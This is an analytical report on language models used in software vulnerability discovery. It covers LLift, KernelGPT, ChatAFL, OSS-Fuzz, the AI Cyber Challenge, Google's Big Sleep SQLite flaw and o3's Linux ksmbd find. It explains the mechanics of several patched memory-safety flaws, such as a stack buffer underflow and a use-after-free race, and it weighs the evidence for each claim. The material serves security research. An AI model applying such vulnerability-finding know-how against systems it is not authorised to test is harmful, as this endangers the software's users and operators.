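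LLift passed nearly 1,000 of the discarded warnings to GPT-4 and split the analysis of each one into steps. GPT-4 first named the function that was supposed to fill the variable. It then worked out what had to be true for the program to reach the line that used the variable, for instance that the function had returned at least 4. Finally, it checked whether the function always filled the variable under that condition. It could request the source code of other functions, and it had to review its own answers. LLift reported every case that GPT-4 could not rule out.

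LLift reported 26 potential bugs, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be real after reading the code. That is a false alarm on roughly 1.3% of the harmless cases, far below the rates that Dahiya and colleagues measured for much newer models on single functions. LLift's task was far narrower, though, because it checked one variable for one kind of mistake. Its step-by-step procedure also improved the results. On 40 warnings, 13 of them real, a plain request to check the code caught two of the real bugs and raised 15 false alarms, while the full procedure caught all 13 and raised two false alarms.

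The number of confirmed bugs is smaller than people usually quote. Li and colleagues wrote in their introduction that the Linux community had confirmed all 13, but their results section reports confirmation of only four, for which they had sent patches. The peer-reviewed version, *Enhancing Static Analysis for Practical Bug Detection* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2024), also gives four. The 2023 version recommends using models in an "assistive role" and quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 is less effective than existing tools.

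### Models that write for the fuzzer

A kernel fuzzer sends the kernel long sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Most random calls fail at the first check, so Syzkaller, the most widely used kernel fuzzer, relies on descriptions of the inputs each call accepts. Experts write most of these by hand, and many device drivers have none. *KernelGPT* (Yang, Zhao and Zhang, 2024) used GPT-4 to read the source code of drivers and network sockets and write the missing descriptions. Syzkaller's checking tools then tested each description, and GPT-4 repaired the ones that failed. KernelGPT described 532 new calls in under five hours, for $34.

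With these descriptions, Syzkaller triggered 24 unknown kernel bugs. Kernel developers confirmed 21 and fixed 12, and 11 have CVE numbers. These totals come from the March 2025 version, but all the CVE numbers are from the 2023 and 2024 series. One bug was in the driver that maps physical disks to virtual ones, which did not check how much memory a caller asked for. A rule-based generator had already described this driver, but with the wrong device name, so its tests never reached the code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed the bug and suggested a fix.

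Syzkaller found none of the 24 bugs with its existing descriptions. Seventeen were in drivers or sockets with no description, and the other seven were in ones with incomplete descriptions. But with the new descriptions, a 24-hour run reached only 2.3% more kernel code. Yang and colleagues also tried having models write the test inputs directly, and this did notably worse than plain Syzkaller.

ChatAFL, published in 2024, applied a similar idea to network servers by adding GPT-3.5 to an existing fuzzer, AFLNet. A server may accept a message only after certain others, so a fuzzer that changes messages at random rarely gets far into an exchange. ChatAFL prompted GPT-3.5 for the format of each protocol's messages, for message types missing from the starting inputs, and for a promising next message whenever the fuzzer stopped making progress.

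ChatAFL found nine unknown flaws in three of six widely used servers. The developers had confirmed seven and fixed three by the time the researchers submitted their paper. Given the same running time on the same versions, AFLNet on its own found three of the nine, and another fuzzer, NSFuzz, found those three and one more. Both missed a use-after-free in a media server that appeared only after a client had paused playback. The starting inputs contained no pause request, and GPT-3.5 had added one.

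Google did this on a larger scale. OSS-Fuzz needs a small program, called a fuzz target, to feed generated inputs to each part of the code, and Google began using models to write these targets in 2023. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (20 November 2024) announced 26 new vulnerabilities found with targets that a model had written or improved. The model drafts a target, fixes compilation errors and runs the target briefly to catch mistakes. After a longer run, it judges whether a crash comes from the project or from the target. Human reviewers checked the results before Google reported them. SC Media reported that all 26 came from targets written by code-bison, a Google model for programming.

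The best-known of the 26 was CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, a flaw that let the code read and write outside its allocated memory. Google thought the flaw had probably been there for two decades and that no existing human-written target could have found it. The company reported it on 16 September 2024, and the fix came out on 16 October, before the SQLite find became public. In cJSON, a small data-handling library, a new target exposed a flaw in a function that a human-written target already tested.

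ZeroPath's tool also belongs in this group, but its count of flaws is based mainly on the company's own account and on maintainers' judgments of its reports. That count is therefore weaker evidence than a flaw that kernel developers confirmed.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Each team had to build a "cyber reasoning system" that found and repaired flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. The organizers planted flaws in these projects for the systems to find. According to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*, teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving it existed and patching it correctly, and their scores also depended on speed and accuracy. Axios reported that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave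 the teams over $1 million in model credits. The finalists had to release their systems publicly to collect their prizes.

In the August 2024 semifinal, 42 teams competed on the same five projects, which Openwall (2024) lists as the Linux kernel, SQLite, the web server Nginx, the automation server Jenkins and the text-extraction tool Apache Tika. Their systems found 22 of the 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). Seven teams won $2 million each and went on to the final.

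They also found one bug that nobody had planted. Atlantis, built by Team Atlanta, a group from universities and industry, found it in SQLite's text-search module. The module takes its settings as pairs of names and values. If the last value was missing, the code read a zero from one place past the end of the list and used it as a memory address, a null-pointer dereference that crashed the program. SQLite's developers committed a fix on 6 August, about two months before Google's team found a different SQLite flaw.

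Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* concedes that human researchers might call the bug trivial. The competition gave no points for unknown bugs, so teams had no reason to look for them, and one bug in five projects is probably a low estimate of what the systems could find. The post does not separate the agents' part in the discovery from that of the conventional analysis running beside them. The find shows that a system built around language models had found an unknown bug in widely used software by August 2024. It is weaker evidence that such systems can find serious flaws, because a missing setting that crashes a program is seldom much use to an attacker. Google Project Zero (2024) said the bug inspired its own tests on SQLite.

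### The final of August 2025

In the final, seven systems ran without human help for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition. They searched 54 million lines of code. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 70 planted flaws, of which the teams together found 54 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA's results page gives 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63 planted flaws. The page also describes the 68% as the share of found flaws that were patched, but 43 of 54 is 80%. With either total, the systems found a much larger share of the flaws than the 37% found in the semifinal.

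Some of the planted flaws were not subtle. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, reviewed the ones planted in his project. The organizers had invented whole protocol handlers to hold some of them, and he called one null-pointer bug "maybe not so sneaky". A high score on such flaws is weak evidence that a system can find the ones that survive in mature code.

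The 18 real flaws that the teams found are better evidence. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reported that twelve were in Java projects and six in C, and that maintainers had discovered and patched one of the C flaws in parallel. The systems wrote 11 patches, all for the Java flaws, and three of the patches came without an input demonstrating the problem. The organizers counted the 18 flaws while the teams were still reporting them to maintainers.

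DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison is misleading. The slides count a proof, a patch, a report in a standard format or a bundle of these as a successful task, so one flaw could count several times. They also list total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on models. At $152 each, that total would mean about 2,360 successes, but seven teams scoring all four ways on all 72 flaws could have had at most 2,016. The $152 figure therefore probably leaves out much of the computing cost. Dividing the full $359,000 by 72 gives about $5,000 per distinct flaw. This overstates a single team's computing cost, since seven teams searched the same code, but it leaves out two years of development.

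After the final, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million for finding and fixing flaws in important open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 flaws by March 2026.

### How the finalists divided the work

Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize. Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who led it, said in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that his team had started out skeptical of AI tools and changed its mind during the competition. Its system, Atlantis, added language models to fuzzing and to symbolic execution, which treats a program's input as an unknown and solves for the values that reach a given line. For Java, Atlantis concentrated on calls known to be dangerous, such as those that run operating-system commands. Some agents mapped the code that led to these calls. Another discarded false alarms and worked out the conditions for triggering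 each remaining flaw, and another wrote an input to demonstrate it.

Trail of Bits, which had written in 2023 that Codex and GPT-4 were not ready for smart-contract audits, took second place with Buttercup, a system that also combined fuzzing with language models. Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19.

Theori, in third place, relied mainly on models. Tyler Nighswander, its team leader, told reporters that the system would still function without its non-AI part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Theori mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, spent the least per patched flaw and found the most real Java flaws. Its *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* describes agents that wrote their proofs without any input from fuzzers. In a practice round on SQLite, these agents found many ways to crash the program that the organizers had not planted, at least two of them security-critical.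 The organizers had supplied the program that fed queries to SQLite, so the agents did not have to work out how to get input to it.

### Who gets the credit

Most of the earlier projects either ran the conventional tool without the model or estimated what it would have found.

| Pipeline | Model's part | Conventional tool's part | New bugs | Found without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLift, 2023 | Judges whether a warning is real | Flags the suspicious place | 13 claimed, 4 confirmed | UBITect had left these cases undecided |
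| KernelGPT, 2024 | Describes system calls | Generates calls and detects crashes | 24, of which 21 confirmed | None by Syzkaller |
| ChatAFL, 2024 | Supplies message formats and missing messages | Varies the messages and sends them | 9, of which 7 confirmed | 3 by AFLNet, 4 by NSFuzz |
| OSS-Fuzz, 2024 | Writes and repairs fuzz targets | Runs the targets and detects crashes | 26 reported | None, in Google's judgment |

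The last three rows support the view that the model is one part of a pipeline, because in them it never had to notice a flaw. It described an interface or wrote a test program, and the fuzzer found the flaws. GPT-3.5 had failed on all but one of the planted flaws that Kang's group gave it, but it was good enough for ChatAFL because the job was mainly to recall public protocol documents. An expert with enough time could have written the same descriptions.

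On the opposing view, the language models deserve credit because the pipelines found bugs that fuzzing had missed, some after hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. Experts could have written the descriptions that Syzkaller lacked, but for years they had not, and its developers had long wanted a way to automate the work. But the pipelines would also have missed most of these bugs without the fuzzer, so this argument doesn't settle which part deserves the credit.

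The two sides are answering different questions. One is whether adding a language model to these tools turns up anything new. By August 2023, fifteen months before Google's SQLite announcement, LLift had shown that it does, so Schneier's statement in June 2024 that language models "aren't finding new vulnerabilities" was already doubtful as a general claim. The other is whether a model can recognize an unknown flaw in code. The fuzzing projects provide little evidence on this. LLift is relevant because GPT-4 had to judge whether the code was wrong, although UBITect had already identified where to look.

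The weak version of reading 2, that models find only what existing tools had already found, also failed before November 2024, because KernelGPT had found bugs that those tools had not. Its results did not refute the strong version, since a better-prepared fuzzer could have caught those bugs. The OpenSSL flaw comes closest to refuting reading 3, that models find no serious bug in widely used, heavily tested software. But Google did not claim that an attacker could exploit it, although it made that claim about the SQLite flaw.

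## Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw of 2024

On 1 November 2024 Google announced that an agent called Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in the database engine SQLite. Project Zero and Google DeepMind had developed the agent from Naptime. Big Sleep did not use a fuzzer, unlike most of the earlier projects, in which a fuzzer triggered the bugs and the model only helped it reach them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, read the source code, wrote test queries, ran them in a debugger and explained the crash. The bug it found was not the one it had been searching for.

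### An ordinary code change as the starting point

Developers build SQLite into their own programs to store and search data without a separate server. The project also supplies a shell, a small program for typing queries directly. The Big Sleep team had been measuring its progress on small programs with known flaws, and its first extensive experiment on real software was with SQLite.

The researchers collected recent commits, which are recorded changes to a program's code, and manually removed those that were trivial or changed only documentation. For each remaining commit, they gave the agent the developer's note and the changed lines, and asked it to search the current version of SQLite for related problems that might not have been fixed.

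In the successful run, the agent started from a large change to how SQLite handles search conditions shared between parts of a query. Nothing in the team's account identifies the change as a security fix, and the agent itself thought that the old code might have caused slow queries or wrong results. Google Project Zero called this approach variant analysis, and some of the press took that to mean that the agent had started from a repaired vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed* described it that way. The agent's hint was weaker than the press implied, because it was reviewing the area around an ordinary change instead of looking for a copy of a known vulnerability.

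### The successful run

The agent first summarized the change and guessed that any remaining vulnerability would be in two functions of the query planner, the part of SQLite that decides how to carry out a query. After several steps of reading the surrounding code, it modified a test the developers had written for the change and ran it in the debugger. The test never reached those functions because it relied on an extension missing from Google's copy of SQLite.

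The agent worked out from the error message that it was missing a virtual table, which the extension would have supplied. A virtual table can be queried like any other table, but its rows come from program code instead of stored data. The agent needed one to make the planner run the suspect functions, so it searched the source code for built-in virtual tables. It listed five and chose `generate_series`, which produces a list of numbers, "for now as a starting point".

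A few steps later, the agent had enough information to write a query that reached one of the suspect functions. That function called planning code belonging to `generate_series`, where the program crashed. Until then the agent had been vague about the "incorrect constraint handling" it hoped to trigger, and it had suspected the right kind of mistake but in the wrong function. The team said human researchers often work this way, starting with one idea and ending with a test for a slightly different bug.

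Prior knowledge and luck both helped. In other runs the model often went straight to `generate_series`, apparently because it already knew the table, and the researchers wrote that the agent seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did. If it had chosen another of the five tables in the successful run, it would presumably have missed the bug. But the model is very unlikely to have remembered the bug, because the faulty code was less than seven weeks old.

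### A column numbered −1

A query usually includes conditions, such as requiring `start` to equal 5. SQLite passes each condition to the planning code with the number of the column it concerns. In `generate_series`, `value` is column 0, `start` is 1, `stop` is 2 and `step` is 3. A query can also set a condition on the row's identifying number, which is not one of these columns, and SQLite marks this case with −1.

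The planning code keeps a list with seven positions, the first three for `start`, `stop` and `step`. It finds the right one by subtracting 1 from the column number, which gives 0, 1 or 2. For a condition on the row number, the column number is −1, so the subtraction gives −2 and the program overwrites whatever is stored two places before the start of the list. This is a stack buffer underflow. The stack is the memory where a function keeps its temporary data. When Google tested versions built for release, the write damaged the address that the function used to find its next condition, so the researchers judged the flaw likely to be exploitable. The effect depended on how the compiler had arranged the memory.

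The older code was safe because it ignored every condition on a column numbered below 1, which covered both `value` (column 0) and the row number (column −1). On 22 August 2024, according to the project's public log (SQLite, 2024), SQLite extended `generate_series` to use conditions on `value`. The developer replaced the broad check with one for column 0 alone, so conditions on the row number were no longer ignored. SQLite's fix, recorded on 9 October, restored the broad check around the new code. The flaw had existed for 48 days and had not appeared in an official release.

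The developers had also written an assertion, a check that stops the program when a stated condition is false, which required the position to be between 0 and 2. The new code broke this rule. Developers usually leave assertions out of released programs, but Google had kept them in the copy it gave the agent. The faulty query therefore stopped the program with a message that named the function and the broken rule, while a release version might have kept running with damaged memory.

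Given this message, the agent explained the crash correctly. It traced the bad position to the special value, wrote a query to trigger that case, and confirmed that the query crashed the program. Its reasoning contained small errors. It treated column 0 as dangerous, although the code handled that column separately, and it swapped the numbers of `stop` and `step`. The team considered the final summary almost ready to send to the developers. This explanation is the best evidence in the run that the model understood the flaw, but it came after the crash. The agent did not recognize the mistake by reading the faulty function, which is what the university benchmarks had asked models to do.

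### Why fuzzing had missed it

The query that triggers the bug is short, so the team asked why fuzzing had not found it. The main reason was build settings. OSS-Fuzz tested a version of SQLite without `generate_series`. Another fuzzing program in the project included it, but used a copy of the planning code from before the mistake. SQLite also had a configuration for fuzzing the same shell that the agent used, but few people seem to have run it. As with GStreamer and Ormandy's Mozilla flaw, a long history of fuzzing did not mean that anyone had fuzzed the code in question.

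The researchers then tried to find the bug with AFL, a widely used fuzzer. They followed SQLite's instructions and checked that the starting samples contained the table's name and the keyword for the row number. AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours, or about six days on one processor core. They also added the necessary words to AFL's dictionary, but concluded that it would find the bug quickly only if it started from a sample very close to the crashing query. Code coverage was little help, probably because ordinary queries already run the faulty lines, which fail only when given the value −1.

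This check shows that the bug was not trivial for AFL, but it provides little evidence about other fuzzers. The team admitted that AFL suits a text language like SQL poorly, because most random changes produce a query that SQLite rejects at once. A fuzzer written to produce valid queries would not have this problem. The 150 CPU-hours were also few compared with years of continuous fuzzing. AFL had one advantage over the agent, since the researchers already knew which table and keyword mattered. They did not report how much computing the agent used, so it is unclear whether it used more than AFL.

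### What the team claimed as a first

Google Project Zero believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown "exploitable memory-safety ...". The qualifiers matter because models had already helped to find many unknown bugs, and almost every part of the phrase excludes some earlier discovery.

| Earlier find | Why it falls outside the claim |
|---|---|
| Linux kernel bugs that GPT-4 confirmed from a static analyzer's warnings, 2023 | No agent running tests, and no finding that an attacker could exploit them |
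| Kernel and server bugs from KernelGPT and ChatAFL | A fuzzer found them |
| The flaw that GPT-4 found on an unnamed website, February 2024 | Not a memory error, and not in widely used software |
| Team Atlanta's SQLite bug, August 2024 | A crash that Google did not count as exploitable |
| The OpenSSL flaw, September 2024 | A fuzzer found it, using a test program that a model had written |

Within these limits the claim is plausible, and none of the earlier discoveries described here contradicts it. It is much narrower than some of the headlines. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Big Sleep AI model sets world first* (2024) described the claimed first as the use of AI to find a previously unknown vulnerability, but Team Atlanta had already done that in SQLite. TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats* called the flaw critical and said the agent found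 it "seemingly all on its own", although people had chosen the program, the code changes and the build settings.

### Which readings it overturned

Big Sleep's find refutes reading 1, that models find no unknown bugs. People who credit a model for a joint find could have rejected that reading in 2023, but this time the agent had only a code browser, a debugger and similar tools, none of which searches for bugs. SQLite's developers accepted the report and fixed the code the same day, which makes this a documented counterexample, unlike the case of the unnamed website.

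The weak version of reading 2, that models find only what existing tools have already found, is also wrong, since neither OSS-Fuzz nor SQLite's own tests had caught the bug. The strong version has not been refuted. The researchers called their results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably be "at least as effective" at finding vulnerabilities. This concession deserves considerable weight because Google had an incentive to promote the result, but it was an opinion, since the team had not built such a fuzzer.

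Reading 3, that models find no serious bug in widely used, heavily tested software, is harder to score. SQLite is widely used, but the flaw was less widespread than the program. Glazunov (2024) explained in the bug report, *SQLite3 generate_series Stack Buffer Underflow*, that only the shell includes `generate_series` by default, while the library that developers build into their programs does not, and concluded that "the impact of the issue is limited". The person typing queries into a shell is usually its owner, who has nothing to gain from exploiting the flaw. A developer could have exposed the flaw by adding the extension to a program that accepts strangers' queries, but only by using unreleased code.

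SQLite is also heavily tested, but fuzzers had not properly tested this function since the August change. Under the standard set out earlier, testing counts only if it reached the code, so the find does not meet reading 3. Google claimed a flaw in widely used software and described the project as well fuzzed, without saying the same of the function. A strict scorer should therefore wait for a later discovery, while a lenient one can date the reversal to November 2024.

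The announcement gives no evidence for or against reading 4, that models do not find such bugs reliably or cheaply enough to matter. The team did not say how many code changes it had tried, how many runs had failed or what they had cost. There were other runs, because the researchers compared the model's choice of tables across them. The published account is consistent with, for example, one flaw found in 20 runs or one in 2,000. Like Naptime's, the agent's harness limited false positives by requiring a crash. Google's *A summer of security* reports several later finds by Big Sleep, which are better evidence on reliability than this single find.

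### How skeptics and the press answered

Most of the published doubts were about the flaw's importance. A commenter on Hacker News quoted the bug report's remark about the shell and doubted that either Google or Team Atlanta had found anything exploitable. Another thought the announcement read like marketing by people told to produce a result, and was suspicious of the large number of contributors, 16. Lyons reported in The Register that a crash would happen in SQLite's executable, not its library. These limits were therefore public, but much of the coverage left them out.

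Slashdot readers commenting on spatwei's *Google's Big Sleep LLM Agent Discovers Exploitable Bug In SQLite* objected that the flaw had never been released and that the project might have caught it before release. The second point is fair, since SQLite was still developing the version that contained the flaw, but it can't be proven. The August change had already gone unnoticed for nearly seven weeks. One reader quoted a statement that every past SQLite vulnerability required an attacker who could run arbitrary queries or supply a malicious database file, and could think of nobody who used SQLite in a way that created a real risk. Two others suspected, without offering evidence, that somebody had planted the bug to advertise the agent. The project's log shows a large new feature in which one line became too narrow, which is an easy mistake to make.

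Another Slashdot reader thought bug hunting was a perfect use for AI because people can check the results and false positives do little harm. That was nearly true of Big Sleep, whose harness checked for crashes, but not of models that only write reports, like the ones Anley and Trail of Bits had tested.

Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports from researchers, told IT Brew that the demonstration was impressive but that the flaw was "a relatively simple bug" to find. His main caveat was that the agent needed the full source code, which outsiders do not have for products such as Windows or Adobe Reader. This limits attackers and independent researchers more than the companies that make these products, which have the code. Childs expected models to be most useful to developers before release, alongside fuzzing and manual review.

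Childs could be right to use the word "simple" even though Google's researchers wrote that working out how to trigger the bug was not trivial for them. The mistake was a familiar one, a forgotten special case, but reaching it required knowing how SQLite numbers its columns and which tables run their own planning code. ITPro misread the researchers' passage and reported that the flaw would have been difficult to exploit. The researchers were describing the difficulty of triggering it, and they considered exploitation likely.

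People who welcomed the result often credited the model's skill at recognizing patterns. Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, thought the key insight was that a description of an old vulnerability is a good way to find new ones like it. That fits the team's stated reasons for its method better than it fits the successful run, which began with an ordinary code change and ended at a bug only loosely related to it. Clive Robinson, commenting under Schneier's post, was more doubtful. He expected AI-guided fuzzing to find new instances of known kinds of flaw but not new kinds. The SQLite bug is consistent with his view, since programs have mishandled special values for decades. But most vulnerabilities are new instances of old kinds, as he acknowledged, so a tool with this limit could still find most of what human researchers look for.

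The team presented the result as only a start. Mark Brand, one of its members, told IT Brew that the researchers wanted to move on to larger software such as operating systems and web browsers. He expected many open research questions there, because the vulnerability becomes "a very small needle in a giant haystack".

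## o3 and the Linux kernel flaw of 2025

On 22 May 2025, less than seven months after the SQLite announcement, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that OpenAI's o3 had found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. He gave o3 some source code and a question, and it wrote an answer without using an agent, debugger or other tool. University benchmarks had tested models in much the same way over the previous two years, with poor results. Unlike Google, Heelan also published how many times he had run the model and how often it had failed.

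### A flaw he already knew

Heelan had been auditing ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol. He had started the audit as a break from building tools around language models and had found several flaws by hand. After OpenAI released o3, he tested the model on one of these flaws, CVE-2025-37778.

The flaw is a use-after-free. When a client logs in, ksmbd creates a session and attaches a record that identifies the user. If a client with a valid session authenticates again through Kerberos, a common login system, ksmbd frees the old record. The code assumes that the login procedure will then supply a new record, or that nothing will use the old one again. But a login can fail without supplying a new record, and other parts of the server can still use the old one.

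To find the flaw, a reader has to work out how a valid session gets to this point, which paths leave the record unreplaced, and what else might use it. Heelan considered this neither trivial nor very complicated. He could have walked a colleague through it in ten minutes, and it required little knowledge of the rest of the kernel.

Heelan wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated system, so he chose code by a rule that such a system could follow. The whole kernel would not fit in o3's context window, as *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) points out, and models also get worse as the input grows. ksmbd has a separate function, called a handler, for each command a client can send. Heelan gave o3 the handler that sets up a session and the functions it calls directly or indirectly, to a depth of three calls, along with the code that receives requests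 and closes connections. This came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens.

In the prompt, Heelan told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, described ksmbd and the kind of attacker to consider, and urged o3 to report nothing rather than a false positive. He had not tested whether any of this wording helped, and compared it to "saying a prayer".

o3 found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs he made with the same query. He counted 66 runs in which o3 concluded that there was no bug, and 28 false positives. The three figures add up to 102, so either one is slightly off or some runs produced more than one report, but the discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

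Heelan called this a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but 100 runs are too few to establish that. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 8 to 3 would still appear by chance about one time in five. The gap between o3 and Sonnet 3.5 is more reliable, since one that wide would appear by chance less than one time in a hundred. Sonnet 3.7's reports read like a log of its thoughts, and in the Hacker News discussion *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, a reader called KTibow suggested that Heelan had run the model without its separate thinking mode, which may have put it at a disadvantage. The 8% figure comes from a single flaw, so it may not be typical. Heelan promised a later post on how o3 did with his other ksmbd flaws.

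### Two connections and one user record

For a harder test, Heelan gave o3 the handlers for all the commands at once, along with the code for opening and closing connections, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens in total. If o3 could still find flaws in that much code, a tool could pass it whole files. In another 100 runs, o3 found the known flaw only once. But in the output of the other runs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar flaw that he had not known about.

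Since version 3.0, SMB has allowed a client to attach two connections to the same session. Suppose a request on one connection is writing to a file and needs the user record to check who is asking. Meanwhile the client logs off on the other connection. The logoff handler waits only for requests on its own connection to finish, then frees the user record and clears the session's pointer to it. The write request on the first connection may then read memory that the kernel has released and perhaps reused.

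Programmers usually prevent this with a reference count, a tally of how many parts of a program are using an object, so that nothing frees it too early. o3 correctly pointed out that ksmbd kept such a count for the session but not for the user record. It also claimed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code in the kernel, or at least crash it, depending on the timing. Heelan's post describes no test of either outcome on a running machine.

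Anyone who reads the logoff handler from top to bottom will probably think it careful, because it waits, frees the record and then clears the pointer. It fails only when another thread, a separate line of execution in the same program, is using the record at the same moment. To see this, a reader has to combine several facts from different places:

- Two connections can share one session.
- Different threads can serve them.
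- The handler waits for only one of them.
- The reference count does not cover the user record.

In Ding and colleagues' tests on single functions, a model would have seen little beyond the handler itself. The flaw would also have been hard for a fuzzer to find, because triggering it requires two connections and the right timing as well as the right input. As far as Heelan knew, no one had publicly described a model finding a flaw of this kind before.

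The report also exposed a mistake in Heelan's own work. To fix the Kerberos flaw, he had proposed clearing the pointer immediately after freeing the record. The logoff handler already did this and was still vulnerable, because another thread could use the record between the two steps. Heelan had exploited shared sessions in an earlier ksmbd flaw but had not thought of them here. When he reread o3's reports on the Kerberos flaw, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and noticed the problem in others. He wrote that o3's help would in theory have led him to a better fix, but he doubted it would have in practice, because with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully enough.

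Like o3, the kernel developers say that another thread may still be using the user record. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces their description in *CVE-2025-37899* (2025). According to CVEfeed's *CVE 2025 37899*, the flaw affected kernels from version 5.15 until the fixes in 6.12.28 and 6.14.6. Mišetić's *CVE-2023-0210* explains that ksmbd was also introduced in version 5.15, so the flaw seems to be as old as the server and had been in released kernels for more than three years.

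### What a hundred runs can buy

The value of one success in 100 runs depends on what the other 99 cost. The formula for repeated contest attempts applies here too. At 8% per run, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. At 1% per run, the chance in 100 runs is about 63%, so more than a third of such 100-run searches would miss the flaw.

| Runs | Chance of at least one hit at 8% per run | Chance at 1% per run | False reports to read, at 28 per 100 runs |
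|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% | fewer than one |
| 10 | 57% | 10% | about 3 |
| 50 | 98% | 39% | 14 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 28 |
| 300 | practically certain | 95% | 84 |

The last column uses the false-positive rate from the first test, because Heelan did not publish a count of false positives for the second. With more runs, false reports accumulate at a constant rate, while the chance of at least one correct report levels off. For a flaw that o3 recognizes in 8% of runs, there is little point in going beyond 50, which on average would produce four correct reports and 14 false ones. Someone checking the reports could start with suspicions that recur across runs, though a model can also repeat a misreading. This would not have helped with the logoff flaw, which Heelan noticed in a single report.

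The formula assumes independent runs, which is reasonable here because each run started afresh with the same prompt. But repetition can't reveal a flaw that a model never recognizes. Sonnet 3.5 found the flaw in none of its 100 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so the test can't show whether the model was incapable of finding the flaw or could find it but happened not to in these runs.

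One success in 100 runs also gives only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5%. If the rate for the logoff flaw was 0.2%, 100 runs had only an 18% chance of producing the report that made Heelan's post famous. Someone who ran a similar test and found nothing had much less reason to write about it, so luck is more likely to be part of the explanation.

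Later work on a larger scale shows that repeated runs produce many duplicate findings. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) reports 324 zero-day findings from repeated runs, representing 125 distinct defects. In a comparison of several models, 110 findings represented 70 defects, only 16 of which were found by more than one model. Trying a different model may therefore add more than running the same one again. The main evaluation still found only 58 of the 228 flaws in the tested build that later updates fixed.

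### The cost of reading

Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. He did not explain the calculation, but two correct reports in 100 runs of the second test would give it. If he calculated it that way, the ratio overstates the reading time, because it counts the runs in which o3 found no bug as noise, and a person can dismiss those in seconds. If the second test had the same rate of false positives as the first, the ratio would be closer to 1 to 14.

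At ten minutes per report, checking 50 false reports would take a little over eight hours, and 14 would take less than two and a half. Either is a short time to spend on finding a kernel flaw that an attacker could reach over a network. But ten minutes is probably optimistic for a claim about two threads, since the reader has to check what each thread can do at every step. At an hour per report, 50 false reports would take more than a working week. Some readers of the post thought Heelan would have found the second flaw himself if he had spent that time auditing. Nobody can test that now, but he had been auditing this server for some time and had missed it.

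The code also had unusually many flaws, with at least two in 12,000 lines. Most parts of the kernel probably have fewer, so the ratio of real findings to false alarms would be worse there.

Heelan proposed filtering the reports automatically. In the comments under his post, he argued that with some way to verify results, it doesn't matter if a model produces "99% nonsense". He recommended thinking of a language model as something like a fuzzer, which also produces mostly worthless attempts and keeps the few that work. On Hacker News, a reader called moyix explained that an agent could send inputs to an unmodified copy of ksmbd until the kernel's memory checker reported an error, as Naptime had done with AddressSanitizer. This check would be less reliable for the logoff flaw than for an ordinary overflow, because a test with the wrong timing would find nothing and make a real flaw look like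 a false positive.

### Similar flaws, chosen code and an expert reader

A commenter named Ryan told Heelan that language models understand nothing, and that it was unsurprising for o3 to find a flaw so closely related to the one Heelan was testing it on. Heelan replied that he was not claiming human-like understanding. He said anyone who disliked the word "comprehend" could replace it with "solve", a word he would also use for a fuzzer.

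The two flaws are related, since both involve freeing the same user record too early. Heelan's instructions to o3 mentioned only the general type of flaw, so they did not reveal the answer. His choice of target better explains the similarity, because he gave o3 code that handles user records and asked about memory freed too early.

Similar flaws had also been reported earlier. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session User Object Race Condition Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) describes missing locks in the handling of a query and the logoff command. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2023) describes the same kind of mistake between session setup and logoff. o3 may have seen these advisories in training, and they would have been a good hint to look closely at logoff, but kernel developers and human researchers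 had the same hint for two years. The logoff flaw was a new instance of a familiar mistake, the kind of flaw that OpenZeppelin's team had said in 2023 GPT-4 could find.

Other readers focused on how much Heelan had done for the model. On the programmers' forum Lobsters, the user river compared the test to rewording a question until a model gives the answer the asker already knows. Another, grayhatter, thought 8 successes in 100 stretched the meaning of "find". A third, taras, praised the post as a rare controlled experiment.

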